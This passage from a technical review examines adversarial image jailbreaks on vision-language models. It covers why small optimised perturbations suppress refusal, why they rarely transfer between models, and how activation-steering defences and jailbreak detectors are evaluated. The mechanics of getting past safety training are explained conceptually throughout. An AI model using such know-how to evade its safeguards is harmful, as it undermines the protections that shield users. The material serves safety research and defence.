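A textbook example shows how changes too small to notice can add up. A colour image 224 pixels square has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the refusal score is a weighted sum of them,

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + k$$

where each weight in $w$ is either 0.001 or −0.001 and $k$ is a constant. Now change every value by 8/255, or about 0.031. If each one moves in the direction that lowers the score, the effects add up:

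$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.012$$

The two changes would look about equally faint, but the aligned one has nearly 400 times the effect. If the score is the log-odds of refusal and starts at 3, the model has about a 95% chance of refusing. The aligned change lowers that to about 15%, while the random one leaves it at 95%. This fits a finding by Liu, Shang and colleagues that obscuring photographs with random noise did not make LLaVA-1.5-7B less safe.

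Real networks depart from this example in several ways. Their sensitivity is not spread evenly over the pixels. For a maximum change of $\epsilon$ per value, the aligned and random effects are

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

and the ratio between them is largest when all the weights have the same size. If only 1% of the values mattered, and mattered equally, the advantage of alignment would fall from about 390 to about 39.

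The score of a real network is also not a linear function of the pixels. Attention weights and rescaling steps depend on the image, so the gradient changes as the image does, and it predicts the effect of small changes better than that of large ones. In a linear model, raising the limit from 16 to 64 would quadruple the possible effect. In MiniGPT-4, the same increase raised the attack success rate only from 44.55% to 49.09%. A success rate need not rise in proportion to an internal score, but the small increase suggests that these perturbations could achieve most of their effect within the tighter limit.

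Lowering one score does not guarantee a harmful answer, but a perturbation that changes only the first few words of the reply can make one much more likely.

### What optimised images do to activations

The linear example explains why small changes can have large effects, but not which signals inside the model they alter. An optimised image could move the activation along the compliance direction, from the region of refused requests towards the region of answered ones. It could act like an instruction that the model follows as if the user had typed it. Or it could leave the refusal signal largely intact and make a compliant opening more likely in some other way. These possibilities overlap, because a typed instruction might itself move the activation towards compliance.

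Wei and colleagues measured how far activations moved along the compliance direction for 750 HADES inputs with images optimised on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In that model's middle and deep layers, the shift towards compliance was larger for requests the model answered than for those it refused. But each optimised image was combined with a generated scene and harmful writing, which shift activations towards compliance on their own.

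The optimised part seems to have contributed little to the success rates. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 76.1% of the requests with the optimised part and 84.9% of HADES requests with only the scene and the writing. ShareGPT4V-7B answered 58.2% and 71.7%, respectively. The shift the team measured may therefore come mostly from what the pictures showed.

The team also tested whether an optimised patch could jailbreak LLaVA-1.5-7B without using the compliance direction. During optimisation, a correction removed large movements along that direction, and the optimisation penalised patches that triggered it. The best of these patches succeeded on 14% of 100 requests, compared with 12% for a patch optimised without regard to the correction.

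This could mean that there is no easy way around the compliance direction, but the ordinary patch was too weak to show which routes a stronger one would take. Even with the correction switched off, it succeeded on only 79% of the requests, which is no better than the 84.9% for the full set of the same kind of images without a patch.

Images can be made to use a refusal-related direction in a model's activations. In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) optimised images to imitate the effect of steering LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B away from refusal by changing their activations directly. They measured refusal by giving the model pairs of answers, one refusing and one complying, and calculating the refusing answer's share of the probability. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this share fell from 64.3% to 41.7% with the image and to 33.4% with direct steering, so the image produced much of the same effect.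 An image optimised only for a harmful reply might work differently, because its optimisation doesn't target that direction.

Wang, Wang and Zhang masked random sets of visual tokens in optimised images and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each token contributed to a compliant reply. They then compared the activation for the whole image with the activation after masking the most influential tokens. The average difference is a direction that describes the image's effect without a harmful request, because they calculated it with an empty user message.

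Steering against this direction, which was taken from images, undid more of the attack than steering along a refusal direction taken from text. In Qwen2-VL, with pixel changes of at most 16, the attack success rate fell from 67.27% to 6.06% with the image direction and to 29.09% with the text direction. In a separate test of output toxicity, the score fell from 50.50% to 15.52% with the image direction and to 46.14% with the text direction.

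A text refusal direction therefore seems to capture only part of what optimised images do. The comparison is uneven, though, because the image direction came from the same kind of attack it was tested on, and the steering methods differed. With pixel changes of at most 64, the two directions produced similar attack success rates in both models. The text direction's partial success is also hard to interpret, because pushing a model towards refusal can restore refusals regardless of why they were lost. The angle between the two directions would be more direct evidence.

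These images seem to act somewhat like an added instruction. Schaeffer and colleagues found that one optimised image made the attacked model answer many different harmful requests, including some they had not used in the optimisation, so the image evidently did not need to contain anything specific to the request. A general instruction to comply would also work across requests, but so would a fixed shift along the compliance direction.

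An optimised image is more closely comparable to the soft prompt that Tang and colleagues trained to make models refuse, but it is designed to make them comply. It can also use many more vectors, although only those that the encoder and projector can produce. Researchers could test whether the model treats an image as an instruction by comparing the shift it causes with the shift caused by typed instructions to comply.

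Adversarial images may also undo refusal by reducing the model's attention to safety-related tokens. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that successful attack images reduced Qwen-VL's attention to these tokens by 80%, but the images had been optimised partly for that effect.

Safety training seems to offer little protection against this kind of search. Schaeffer and colleagues needed about the same number of optimisation steps whether or not a model's backbone had had safety training. They add that building a vision-language model can unintentionally undo some of that training, so the comparison may understate how much intact training would help.

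None of these studies isolates the effect of the optimised pixels while also measuring harm and refusal separately. To do so, researchers could pair openly harmful text with a photograph of a bench, and compare the photograph before and after optimisation:

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = h(x,\ \text{bench}+\delta) - h(x,\ \text{bench})$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $x$ is the text. The unchanged photograph is a better baseline than the text alone because adding any image weakens refusal in some models. A random perturbation of the same size would be a useful control. If the refusal signal falls while the harm signal stays, the perturbation has suppressed refusal without hiding the harm. If both signals stay and the model answers anyway, the perturbation must work in some other way. Until someone makes this comparison, the claim that optimised images work through the compliance direction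 is plausible but not established.

### Why an optimised image rarely works on other models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open vision-language models and optimised images against 30 of them, one at a time. A judge model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the replies were. Each image worked on the model it was optimised for and on almost no others, even those with the same image encoder or language backbone. Images optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group, and took no longer to optimise than images for a single model.

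The exceptions were close relatives of the attacked model. When models started from identical weights and differed only in extra training data, an image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. An image optimised against a model after one pass through the training data lost most of its effect after two more passes, when the score was about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack. An image optimised against eight close relatives of a model together usually worked on that model too.

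An optimised perturbation fails to work across many models, which suggests that it exploits details of how one particular model turns pixels into vectors for its backbone. If it meant the same thing to different models, as a photograph of a cake does, it should work on many of them.

How the projector is trained may affect whether an adversarial image works on another model. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models that began with the same encoder, projector and backbone but followed different training schedules. The single-stage schedule trained the projector and backbone together from the start, while the two-stage schedule trained the projector alone first. Images optimised for a single-stage model had no effect on its two-stage counterpart.

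Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a mathematical account. Suppose a model turns its input $x$ into an internal vector $\phi(x)$ and calculates a score $w \cdot \phi(x)$. Another model can give exactly the same score for every input but represent it differently, with

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. Any change to the input has the same effect on both models. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation, the score changes by $w \cdot \delta$ in the original model and by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$ in the other.

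In two dimensions, let $w = (1, 0)$ measure refusal and let $\delta = (-2, 0)$. The original model's refusal score falls by 2. If $Q$ is a quarter turn anticlockwise, then $Q\delta = (0, -2)$ and the other model's score does not change. In 4,096 dimensions, a random rotation leaves about 1.2% of the effect on average, and that remainder is as likely to strengthen refusal as to weaken it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that changes to pixels need not transfer between models as changes to text do, because only text is direct input to the backbone. An image reaches the backbone as vectors from a projector, and each model's projector produces them differently, so the same pixel change causes different internal shifts in different models. When they gave several models the same pictures, no two models had similar vectors just after the projector, although models with the same backbone represented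 the pictures similarly in the final layer.

Their experiments support this account. Text strings optimised on two vision-language models worked on many of 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%. Attacks also transferred when the team optimised the projector's output vectors instead of the pixels. In text-only models, soft prompts rarely worked on independently developed models but often transferred among 13 differently fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. The cosine similarity between these versions' activations averaged above 0.9, while for independently developed models it was below 0.05.

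Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that pixels can be changed in so many ways that each model may have a vast number of perturbations that work on it. The search finds one that works on the attacked models without selecting for those that also work on others. This would explain why attacking eight models is as easy as attacking one. Differences between projectors may also contribute.

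The projector is probably not the whole explanation. In 2024, Rando and colleagues also found no transfer between Chameleon models, which use early fusion rather than attaching an encoder to a finished language model. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent images too differently from one another for attacks to transfer, but did not test any early-fusion models.

Limited transfer is better evidence about the path from pixels to the backbone than about refusal itself. Two models could lose refusal in the same way, for instance through the same kind of shift towards compliance, but need entirely different pixel changes to cause it. The failures do not show that transfer is impossible, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim this. *VISOR++* (2025) reports a single image that imitated steering in two models and had a weak effect in the intended direction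 on models it was not optimised for.

### Visual tokens that match no word

Visual tokens can vary continuously, and optimised images exploit this. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) argues that this continuity is also the main reason images in general get past refusal, because safety training covered only word vectors.

Ding and colleagues describe visual tokens as outliers that often lie away from all the word vectors, rather than between them as a mixture of "cake" and "salad" would. This fits the blank-image results, because even a blank image fills the input with unfamiliar vectors.

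To test their explanation, they replaced each visual token $v$ with the word vector $e_w$ closest to it in direction:

$$v \;\mapsto\; \underset{e_w}{\arg\max}\; \cos(v, e_w)$$

This reduced the rate of unsafe replies by 7% on the harmful pictures and questions in the SPA-VL test set. Offensive pictures often turned into related harmful words, which the backbone's existing safety training could then act on.

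Ding and colleagues call this direct evidence for their hypothesis, but the replacement changes several things at once. It gives the backbone familiar vectors and names the harm in words, as a caption would. It also discards visual detail, and a model may give fewer harmful answers just because it can no longer make out the picture.

The reduction is also modest for a supposed main cause. But that does not refute the explanation, because a long run of nearest words is not ordinary text. The backbone still receives familiar words in an order that its safety training never covered.

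Mapping each visual token to its closest word would work like rounding, which removes small changes. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an image produces a visual token at (0.8, 0.3), which is closest to (1, 0). If a perturbation moves the token to (0.7, 0.4), the closest word stays the same, so the change is lost. Only a larger change, for example to (0.5, 0.6), would switch the word. Rounding would also make the gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attacker could no longer use it to work out how to adjust the pixels.

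The 7% reduction was measured on pictures with harmful content, so it does not show how well rounding would block optimised perturbations. Rounding would probably make them harder to find, because continuous input is easier to search, but the backbone can still fail to refuse when every input vector comes from its own vocabulary. Arditi and colleagues studied an optimised string that suppressed refusal in Qwen 1.8B, and Gupta and colleagues used strings against vision-language models. All of these strings were made entirely of ordinary tokens.

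## What corrections and detectors prove about the cause

Many papers that explain why images weaken refusal also propose a correction and use its success as evidence for the explanation. The researchers single out a component of the model's activations, such as the part of the image-induced shift that points towards compliance, and remove it while the model runs. When the model refuses again, they conclude that the component caused the failure.

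That conclusion needs more support, because anything that makes a model refuse more often lowers the attack success rate. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above 2, and adding any image lowers the score by 2. The table compares a correction that undoes the image's effect with two that raise the score of every input.

| Input | No correction | Undo the image's effect | Add 2 to everything | Add 4 to everything |
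|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Harmful text with image | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Harmless text | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Harmless text with image | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

All three corrections make the model refuse the harmful request with an image, so a study that tests only such requests can't distinguish them. The push of 4 also makes the model refuse harmless requests with images, so testing those separates it from the other two. Only a test on harmless text without an image shows that the push of 2 does more than undo the image's effect.

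### Refusal without a diagnosis

Wei and colleagues compared five defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Three of them change activations:

- CMRM, by Liu, Shang and colleagues, subtracts the shift that a blank image causes.
- ShiftDC, by Zou and colleagues, removes the part of the image-induced shift that makes a request look safe.
- JRS-Rem, their own method, removes the part that points along the compliance direction, but only if that part is large enough relative to the whole shift.

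The other two methods do not change the activations. AdaShield adds an instruction to check the image and text for harmful content, and ECSO, in the version tested here, replaces the image with a caption. The first three columns of results give attack success rates for openly harmful text paired with generated images. The last three give scores on ordinary questions about images, where higher is better.

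| Defence | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam2K | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 80.6% | 39.3% | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
| AdaShield | 28.4% | 32.6% | 23.8% | 27.3 | 39.5 | 1292.3 |
| ECSO | 30.0% | 17.0% | 22.2% | 30.1 | 57.8 | 1505.9 |
| ShiftDC | 67.2% | 44.3% | 33.0% | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| CMRM | 73.8% | 49.2% | 46.2% | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.2% | 12.6% | 19.0% | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

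On all three collections, a written instruction lowered the attack success rate more than ShiftDC or CMRM did, but this doesn't show that the model answered harmful requests because its input lacked the instruction. Similarly, the success of JRS-Rem doesn't by itself show that the compliance component caused the original failure.

Guo and colleagues provide an even clearer example with their method, ReGap. Images and sound cause drift, and ReGap subtracts the part of it that is at right angles to the refusal direction. It subtracts more if a trial correction suggests that the input is harmful. They compared ReGap with ShiftDC and plain refusal steering, which adds the refusal direction to every input. The two safety columns give attack success rates, and the other two give accuracy on ordinary tasks.

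| Model | Correction | Omni-SafetyBench | MM-SafetyBench | OmniBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | None | 65.7% | 76.8% | 32.4% | 25.0% |
| | ShiftDC | 33.1% | 46.3% | 28.0% | 25.2% |
| | ReGap | 20.8% | 14.2% | 34.8% | 25.4% |
| | Refusal steering | 3.3% | 1.8% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | None | 64.1% | 69.8% | 47.8% | 43.4% |
| | ShiftDC | 47.1% | 57.6% | 47.6% | 42.5% |
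| | ReGap | 27.8% | 65.4% | 49.2% | 45.4% |
| | Refusal steering | 19.0% | 23.6% | 30.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | None | 54.5% | 58.1% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| | ShiftDC | 29.2% | 26.9% | 49.2% | 40.4% |
| | ReGap | 27.5% | 36.3% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| | Refusal steering | 25.5% | 21.0% | 35.6% | 25.6% |

Refusal steering had the lowest attack success rate in all three models, but that doesn't make drift the wrong explanation, because refusal steering can also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, it cut accuracy on OmniBench to 15.0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model must have refused many harmless questions or given replies with no usable answer. ReGap kept or slightly improved accuracy on both ordinary tasks, which makes it much better evidence than refusal steering that the correction targets something specific to harmful inputs.

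The results for ReGap are less consistent on MM-SafetyBench, which was not used to calibrate it. The attack success rate fell by 62.6 points in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B but by only 4.4 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. If the drift direction captured the general reason images weaken refusal in MiniCPM-o-4.5, ReGap should have helped more on new images.

One of the published settings also conflicts with the explanation. For MiniCPM-o-4.5 with sound and text, ReGap uses a strength of 0 for inputs it identifies as harmful, which leaves the activations unchanged, and −0.10 for the rest, which adds drift. In the team's own check, it correctly identified 99% of harmful inputs of this kind. Yet the reported attack success rate fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. The setting may be a misprint, but if it is correct, removing drift cannot have produced this improvement.

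### Authors' tests and rivals' tests

Liu, Shang and colleagues found that CMRM brought LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of unsafe replies on VLSafe close to its text-only level but not below it, as we would expect if CMRM undoes the image's effect. Wei and colleagues tested the same model on HADES and found that CMRM lowered the attack success rate by only 3.5 points.

The pictures could explain part of this difference. Those in HADES illustrate the harmful request, and subtracting the effect of a blank image doesn't remove the effect of what they show. But a blank image alone raised the attack success rate on HADES by about 28 points, so removing its effect should have lowered the rate by more than 3.5 points.

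The MME scores suggest that the correction also damaged the model in this test. MME asks two yes-or-no questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Each of its 14 tasks is worth up to 200 points, 100 for the share of correct answers and 100 for the share of images with both answers correct. A model that always answers "yes" gets 50 points per task:

$$14 \times (50 + 0) = 700$$

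With CMRM, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 679.8, ShareGPT4V-7B 701.5 and InternVL-Chat-19B 639.7. These models normally score between about 1,750 and 2,020, but with the correction they did about as well as a model that ignores the picture. Either the correction removes most of what a model has taken from an image, or it was too strong as implemented here. Testing it at several strengths would help to decide which. Without that test, the poor result on HADES is weak evidence against the explanation behind CMRM.

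ShiftDC also did worse than competing methods in most tests run by the groups that proposed them, although it beat ReGap in several, including MM-SafetyBench on two of three models. The two groups tested slightly different versions of ShiftDC. Wei and colleagues calculated the direction from harmful and harmless text, as Zou and colleagues had done. Guo and colleagues used their own refusal direction instead, so their results are less direct evidence of whether images make requests look safe.

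Calibration data could favour a method too. ShiftDC took its harmful examples from MM-SafetyBench, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B it worked much better on that benchmark than on HADES. But CMRM, which needs no harmful examples, also did better on MM-SafetyBench, so calibration data isn't the whole explanation. JRS-Rem took its direction from HADES, and using MM-SafetyBench or RedTeam2K instead changed its attack success rates by at most 1.7 points.

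Authors' own methods tend to win even when nobody intends to be unfair. Researchers know how to tune their own method, choose tests that suit the problem they had in mind, and rarely publish a method that loses. JRS-Rem, ReGap and MARS, the method by D'Incà and colleagues that steers along a text refusal direction after subtracting the effect of plain images, have not met in any of the three papers. Readers may be tempted to rank them by comparing percentages across papers, but the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on HADES show why this fails:

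| Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | attack success rate | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| D'Incà and colleagues | replies without a refusal | 38.0% | 1.7% |
| D'Incà and colleagues | replies judged unsafe | 8.0% | 0.4% |

MARS seems to lower the failure rate by 36.3 points and JRS-Rem by only 1.5, but JRS-Rem could have lowered it by at most 2.4, because almost none of the attacks in that study worked even without a defence. The two rows for MARS describe the same replies, and its apparent benefit falls to 7.6 points when a judge counts only unsafe answers as failures.

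### When damage looks like safety

A correction can also lower the attack success rate by making the model write nonsense. Whether this counts as success depends on the judge:

| Measure | How a meaningless reply counts |
|---|---|
| Majority of three judges (Wei and colleagues) | usually as a refusal |
| Refusal check on MM-SafetyBench (Guo and colleagues) | as a successful attack |
| Conditional rate on Omni-SafetyBench (Guo and colleagues) | not at all |
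| Match with a refusal phrase (D'Incà and colleagues) | as an answer |
| Safety classifier (D'Incà and colleagues) | usually as safe |

The first measure may overstate how well CMRM works. In ShareGPT4V-7B, when the harm was only in the picture, CMRM cut the attack success rate on HADES from 66.8% to 10.8%, nearly matching the 9.2% of JRS-Rem. But it also left the model with an MME score of only 701.5. A model that can no longer interpret a picture can't give a harmful answer about what the picture shows, so the low attack success rate could reflect lost image understanding rather than restored refusal.

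The conditional attack success rate can be low even when a correction has damaged the model, because the judge excludes replies that show no sign that the model understood the request. With ShiftDC, the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on spoken requests fell from 56.6% to 1.0%, but its accuracy on MMAU, a test of questions about sound, fell from 66.0% to 3.2%. Guo and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to unstable or meaningless output. The 1.0% may therefore cover only a small share of the spoken requests.

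When D'Incà and colleagues steered Gemma 3 towards refusal at every layer, its refusal rate on unsafe images fell from 18.2% to 0.8%. Its accuracy on MMMU-Pro also fell, from 26.5% to 17.4%, so the steering had probably disrupted the model too much for it to write a recognisable refusal. A researcher who counted only refusal phrases might conclude that the steering direction does not control refusal in this model, but steering at a single well-chosen layer raised refusals to 43.3%.

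A refusal phrase does not guarantee a safe reply. In InternVL 3.5, MARS raised the share of replies containing a refusal phrase on HADES to 88.3%, but the safety classifier rated only 79.8% of all replies safe. At least 8.5% of replies therefore contained a refusal phrase and were still rated unsafe.

### Over-refusal as evidence

Harmless inputs help show whether a correction restores the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or just makes refusal more common. SASA, a defence that D'Incà and colleagues used for comparison, trains a classifier on activations and replaces replies that the classifier labels unsafe. In Gemma 3, it refused 100% of the HADES inputs, compared with 59.2% for MARS. But on harmless photographs from another collection, SASA refused 71.1% of caption requests, compared with 1.3% for MARS. Someone who saw only the HADES results would choose SASA and might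 conclude that it had found the cause.

A correction can leave a model able to caption harmless photographs and still harm its performance on harder tasks. With MARS, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of these captioning requests, but its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU, a test of exam questions with images, and from 35.6% to 24.5% on the harder MMMU-Pro. The other four models' accuracy barely changed. The paper attributes the fall to over-refusal. The direction or the re-centring evidently affects something in Qwen3.5 that captioning does not require.

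Gemma 3 had a similar problem when MARS ran without its re-centring step. The model still accepted nearly all harmless photographs, but its MMMU-Pro accuracy fell to 17.2%. A study therefore needs both ordinary tasks and requests for captions, because they test different things. The most demanding test would use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a photograph of a kitchen knife with a question about how to store it safely.

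A simpler explanation for JRS-Rem's unchanged task scores is that the method rarely corrects harmless inputs. It makes no correction unless the normalised projection exceeds 0.2, and harmless inputs usually stay below 0.1. The MME score was exactly 1754.9 before and after, which suggests that the correction seldom or never ran. When Wei and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0, any movement towards compliance triggered a correction. ScienceQA accuracy then fell moderately, from 64.0% to 59.3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 81.4% to 77.3% in InternVL-Chat-19B.

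Even at a threshold of 0, each harmless input loses only its own small shift. The missing control would subtract from harmless inputs a shift as large as those typical of successful attacks. If the model then refused the harmless inputs, a subtraction of this size would cause refusals whatever the input, and restored refusals on harmful requests would be little evidence of what the image had done. If the model kept answering, something in the rest of the activation would have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which would support the claim that the model still recognises harm.

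### Random and shuffled directions

Steering experiments need random directions as a control, because any large change to the activations may alter a model's behaviour. Wei and colleagues ran this control on the HADES inputs that combine a generated scene with harmful writing. Removing half of the compliance component lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 84.9% to 46.2%, and removing all of it lowered the rate to 12.4%. Removing the same amount along a random direction left the rate at 84.2%.

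They also tested the reverse, using harmful requests that the model had refused despite the image. When they shifted the model's activations towards compliance by the average amount seen in successful attacks, it answered 79.9% of these requests, compared with 1.6% when the shift was in a random direction. This is more convincing than many steering experiments because real images had caused shifts just as large.

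A random direction is an easy control to beat, however. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random arrow in thousands of dimensions mostly points where they hardly vary. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, therefore added a stricter control. They calculated a refusal direction from questions the model had refused or answered, then shuffled those labels and calculated the difference of the averages again:

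$$v = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}, \qquad v_{\text{shuffled}} = \mu_{\text{random group 1}} - \mu_{\text{random group 2}}$$

The shuffled direction comes from the same activations, so it reflects how they naturally vary, but it has no systematic connection with refusal. The team shuffled labels only within each category of question to keep the mix of subjects the same. They then added each direction at the same layer and strength.

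The study tests harmless questions that the image cannot answer, such as one about an object that isn't in it. A good model should decline these for lack of evidence. The test set contained 900 questions about 176 images, and the table shows how many percentage points each direction added to the refusal rate. The figures for the two controls are calculated from the reported differences.

| Model | Refusal direction | Random direction | Shuffled direction |
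|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | +8.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | +4.4 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +5.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

The refusal direction clearly had an effect that the controls did not. It raised refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 points with each of seven versions of the instructions, and 20 of the 21 increases were statistically distinguishable from zero. The models refused none of 704 requests to describe an image, and their accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point. The experiment used only one random and one shuffled direction per model, so it doesn't show how much the effects of such controls vary.

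Depending on the model and instruction, between 42.6% and 81.6% of the new refusals mentioned insufficient visual evidence, and most of the rest gave no clear reason. A direction that raises the refusal rate on unanswerable questions may therefore make the model more likely to decline without improving its ability to detect missing evidence. The paper concludes that the direction can influence the model's replies, but not that the unmodified model uses it to decide whether a question is answerable.

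The same study tested four training methods, and the results show another weakness of refusal counts. Ordinary supervised training raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 13.9% to 87.7%. But as many as 30.8% of the trained model's replies mixed a refusal with an attempted answer, with or without an instruction to decline when evidence was missing. For a harmful request, such a reply could contain both an apology and the forbidden instructions.

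### A case with a known cause

Control directions can show that a component influences refusal, but an image could still change refusal by another route before it affects that component. Experiments with a known cause help distinguish these possibilities. *When Safety Overrides Vision* tested models on the same harmless questions about images with and without an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain or not visible. Nothing else changed, so the instruction must have caused the additional refusals.

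In the study, suppressing a direction that separated declined from answered questions made the models answer again, even though the instruction was still in place. The direction was only an intermediate step between the instruction and the reply, so finding it would not have shown that the problem began with a sentence in the input.

An image attack could work in the same way. If shifting the activation along the compliance direction restores refusal, then the reply depends on that direction. But the image may have moved the activation because the model missed the harm, because its visual tokens were unfamiliar, or because training had taught the model to be helpful whenever a picture was present. A correction near the end of this chain would work in all three cases.

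The restored answers deserve some care as well. The study calls an answer "grounded" if visible information supports it, whether or not it matches the benchmark's answer. The restored answers therefore need not have been correct. To measure how much the picture mattered, the researchers compared the score of the reply's first token with the original image and with a corrupted one:

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{corrupt}}$$

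The difference remained when models declined to answer. But if a reply that begins with "Not" depends on the image, the model may have represented the answer internally without stating it, or the image may only have affected whether the model declined.

### Testing on unfamiliar attacks

A correction that addresses a general cause should also work on attacks that were not used to develop it. JRS-Rem did so in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its direction came from openly harmful text with HADES pictures, but it also reduced the success rates of five other attacks, which transform, shuffle or optimise their inputs, from 63.7–85.2% to 9.0–14.9%. However, three of the five kept the original harmful text and changed only the image, so they are less varied than five attacks might seem.

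The method was less effective in that model when the harmful content was only in the image. The attack success rate on HADES fell from 67.0% to 35.3%, which was no better than AdaShield's 35.2%. In InternVL-Chat-19B, the rate fell from 67.7% to 3.6%. Because removing the same kind of component worked much better in one model than in the other, the compliance direction may not account equally well for failures in both.

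MARS also transfers to video, although it calculates its refusal direction from text and its correction from plain coloured images. On harmful videos with harmless questions, it raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%. Any defence can also fail against an attacker who knows how it works and searches for inputs that get past it.

### What a detector can recognise

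Detectors try to identify an attack from the model's activations without changing its reply. A successful detector shows that attacks leave a trace in the activations, but that trace may not be what causes the model to answer. For example, the style of an image can reveal an attack without affecting whether the model refuses.

In *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of one layer at a time in four models. Each classifier learned to separate one kind of attack from ordinary questions about images. Classifiers for nearly every layer were almost perfectly accurate on new examples of the same kinds, but much less accurate on other attacks and other harmless inputs. In Janus-Pro-7B, no layer's classifier stayed above 80% accuracy in every test.

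The near-perfect accuracy at almost every layer is itself suspicious, because early layers have done little to combine the picture with the question and so are unlikely to represent what the user wants. A classifier there could instead be separating images of writing on a plain background from photographs. This would also explain why it fails on unfamiliar inputs.

Gan and colleagues conclude that different attacks affect different parts of the model, and their own detector combines several layers. To decide which coordinates of a layer's output $o$ to read, they learn a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, that weakens some coordinates:

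$$o' = (1-m) \odot o, \qquad \min_m \; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + L_{\text{refusal}}(m)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The first term keeps the mask sparse, and the second is small if the model begins its reply to an attack with a refusal. The team calls the coordinates with the largest mask values *JailNeurons*, and a classifier uses their activations to detect attacks.

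The search selects any small change that makes the model output an apology, so the coordinates it finds may have carried the attack, or they may just be effective places to trigger a refusal. Applying the same mask to harmless requests would help distinguish these two possibilities. If the model then refused to describe a photograph of a bench, the mask would be triggering refusals whether or not an attack was present.

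The table shows the share of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B that each detector caught while flagging at most 5% of harmless inputs. JailBreakV is a mixed collection of attacks, including some that put text in an image. HiddenDetect is Jiang and colleagues' detector, built from refusal words in the model's layers. JailDAM compares image and text vectors.

| Detector | JailBreakV | Writing in an image | Optimised images |
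|---|---|---|---|
| JailNeurons, trained on JailBreakV | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| JailNeurons, trained on writing in an image | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 33.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| JailDAM | 91.3% | 92.6% | 34.2% |

The detector trained on writing missed almost half of the optimised images. Training on a more varied collection helped greatly, which suggests that the detector needs training examples of several kinds of trace. HiddenDetect's poor result comes from a rival's test that included only successful attacks. This selection puts a detector based on refusal words at a disadvantage, because attacks that left a strong refusal signal would more often have failed and been excluded.

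These findings may be compatible with the single direction that Wei and colleagues found to work across several kinds of attack. That direction separates harmful requests that the model answers from those it refuses, while Gan and colleagues separate attacks from harmless inputs. Text in an image and an optimised perturbation could affect early layers differently and still cause the same change shortly before the reply. A detector would then need several signals even if one late correction could restore refusal.

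A detector that learns what ordinary inputs look like can also flag harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar. An unusual screenshot, for example, may lie as far from the training photographs as an attack does. According to Wei and colleagues, another recent detector, representational contrastive scoring (Hua and colleagues, 2026), contrasts activations from harmless and malicious inputs. Such a detector can provide evidence about refusal only if its harmless examples have the same image styles and formats as the attacks. The comparison also needs harmful requests that the model refused. If the detector flags those as readily as successful attacks, it is detecting harm rather than the reason the model answered.
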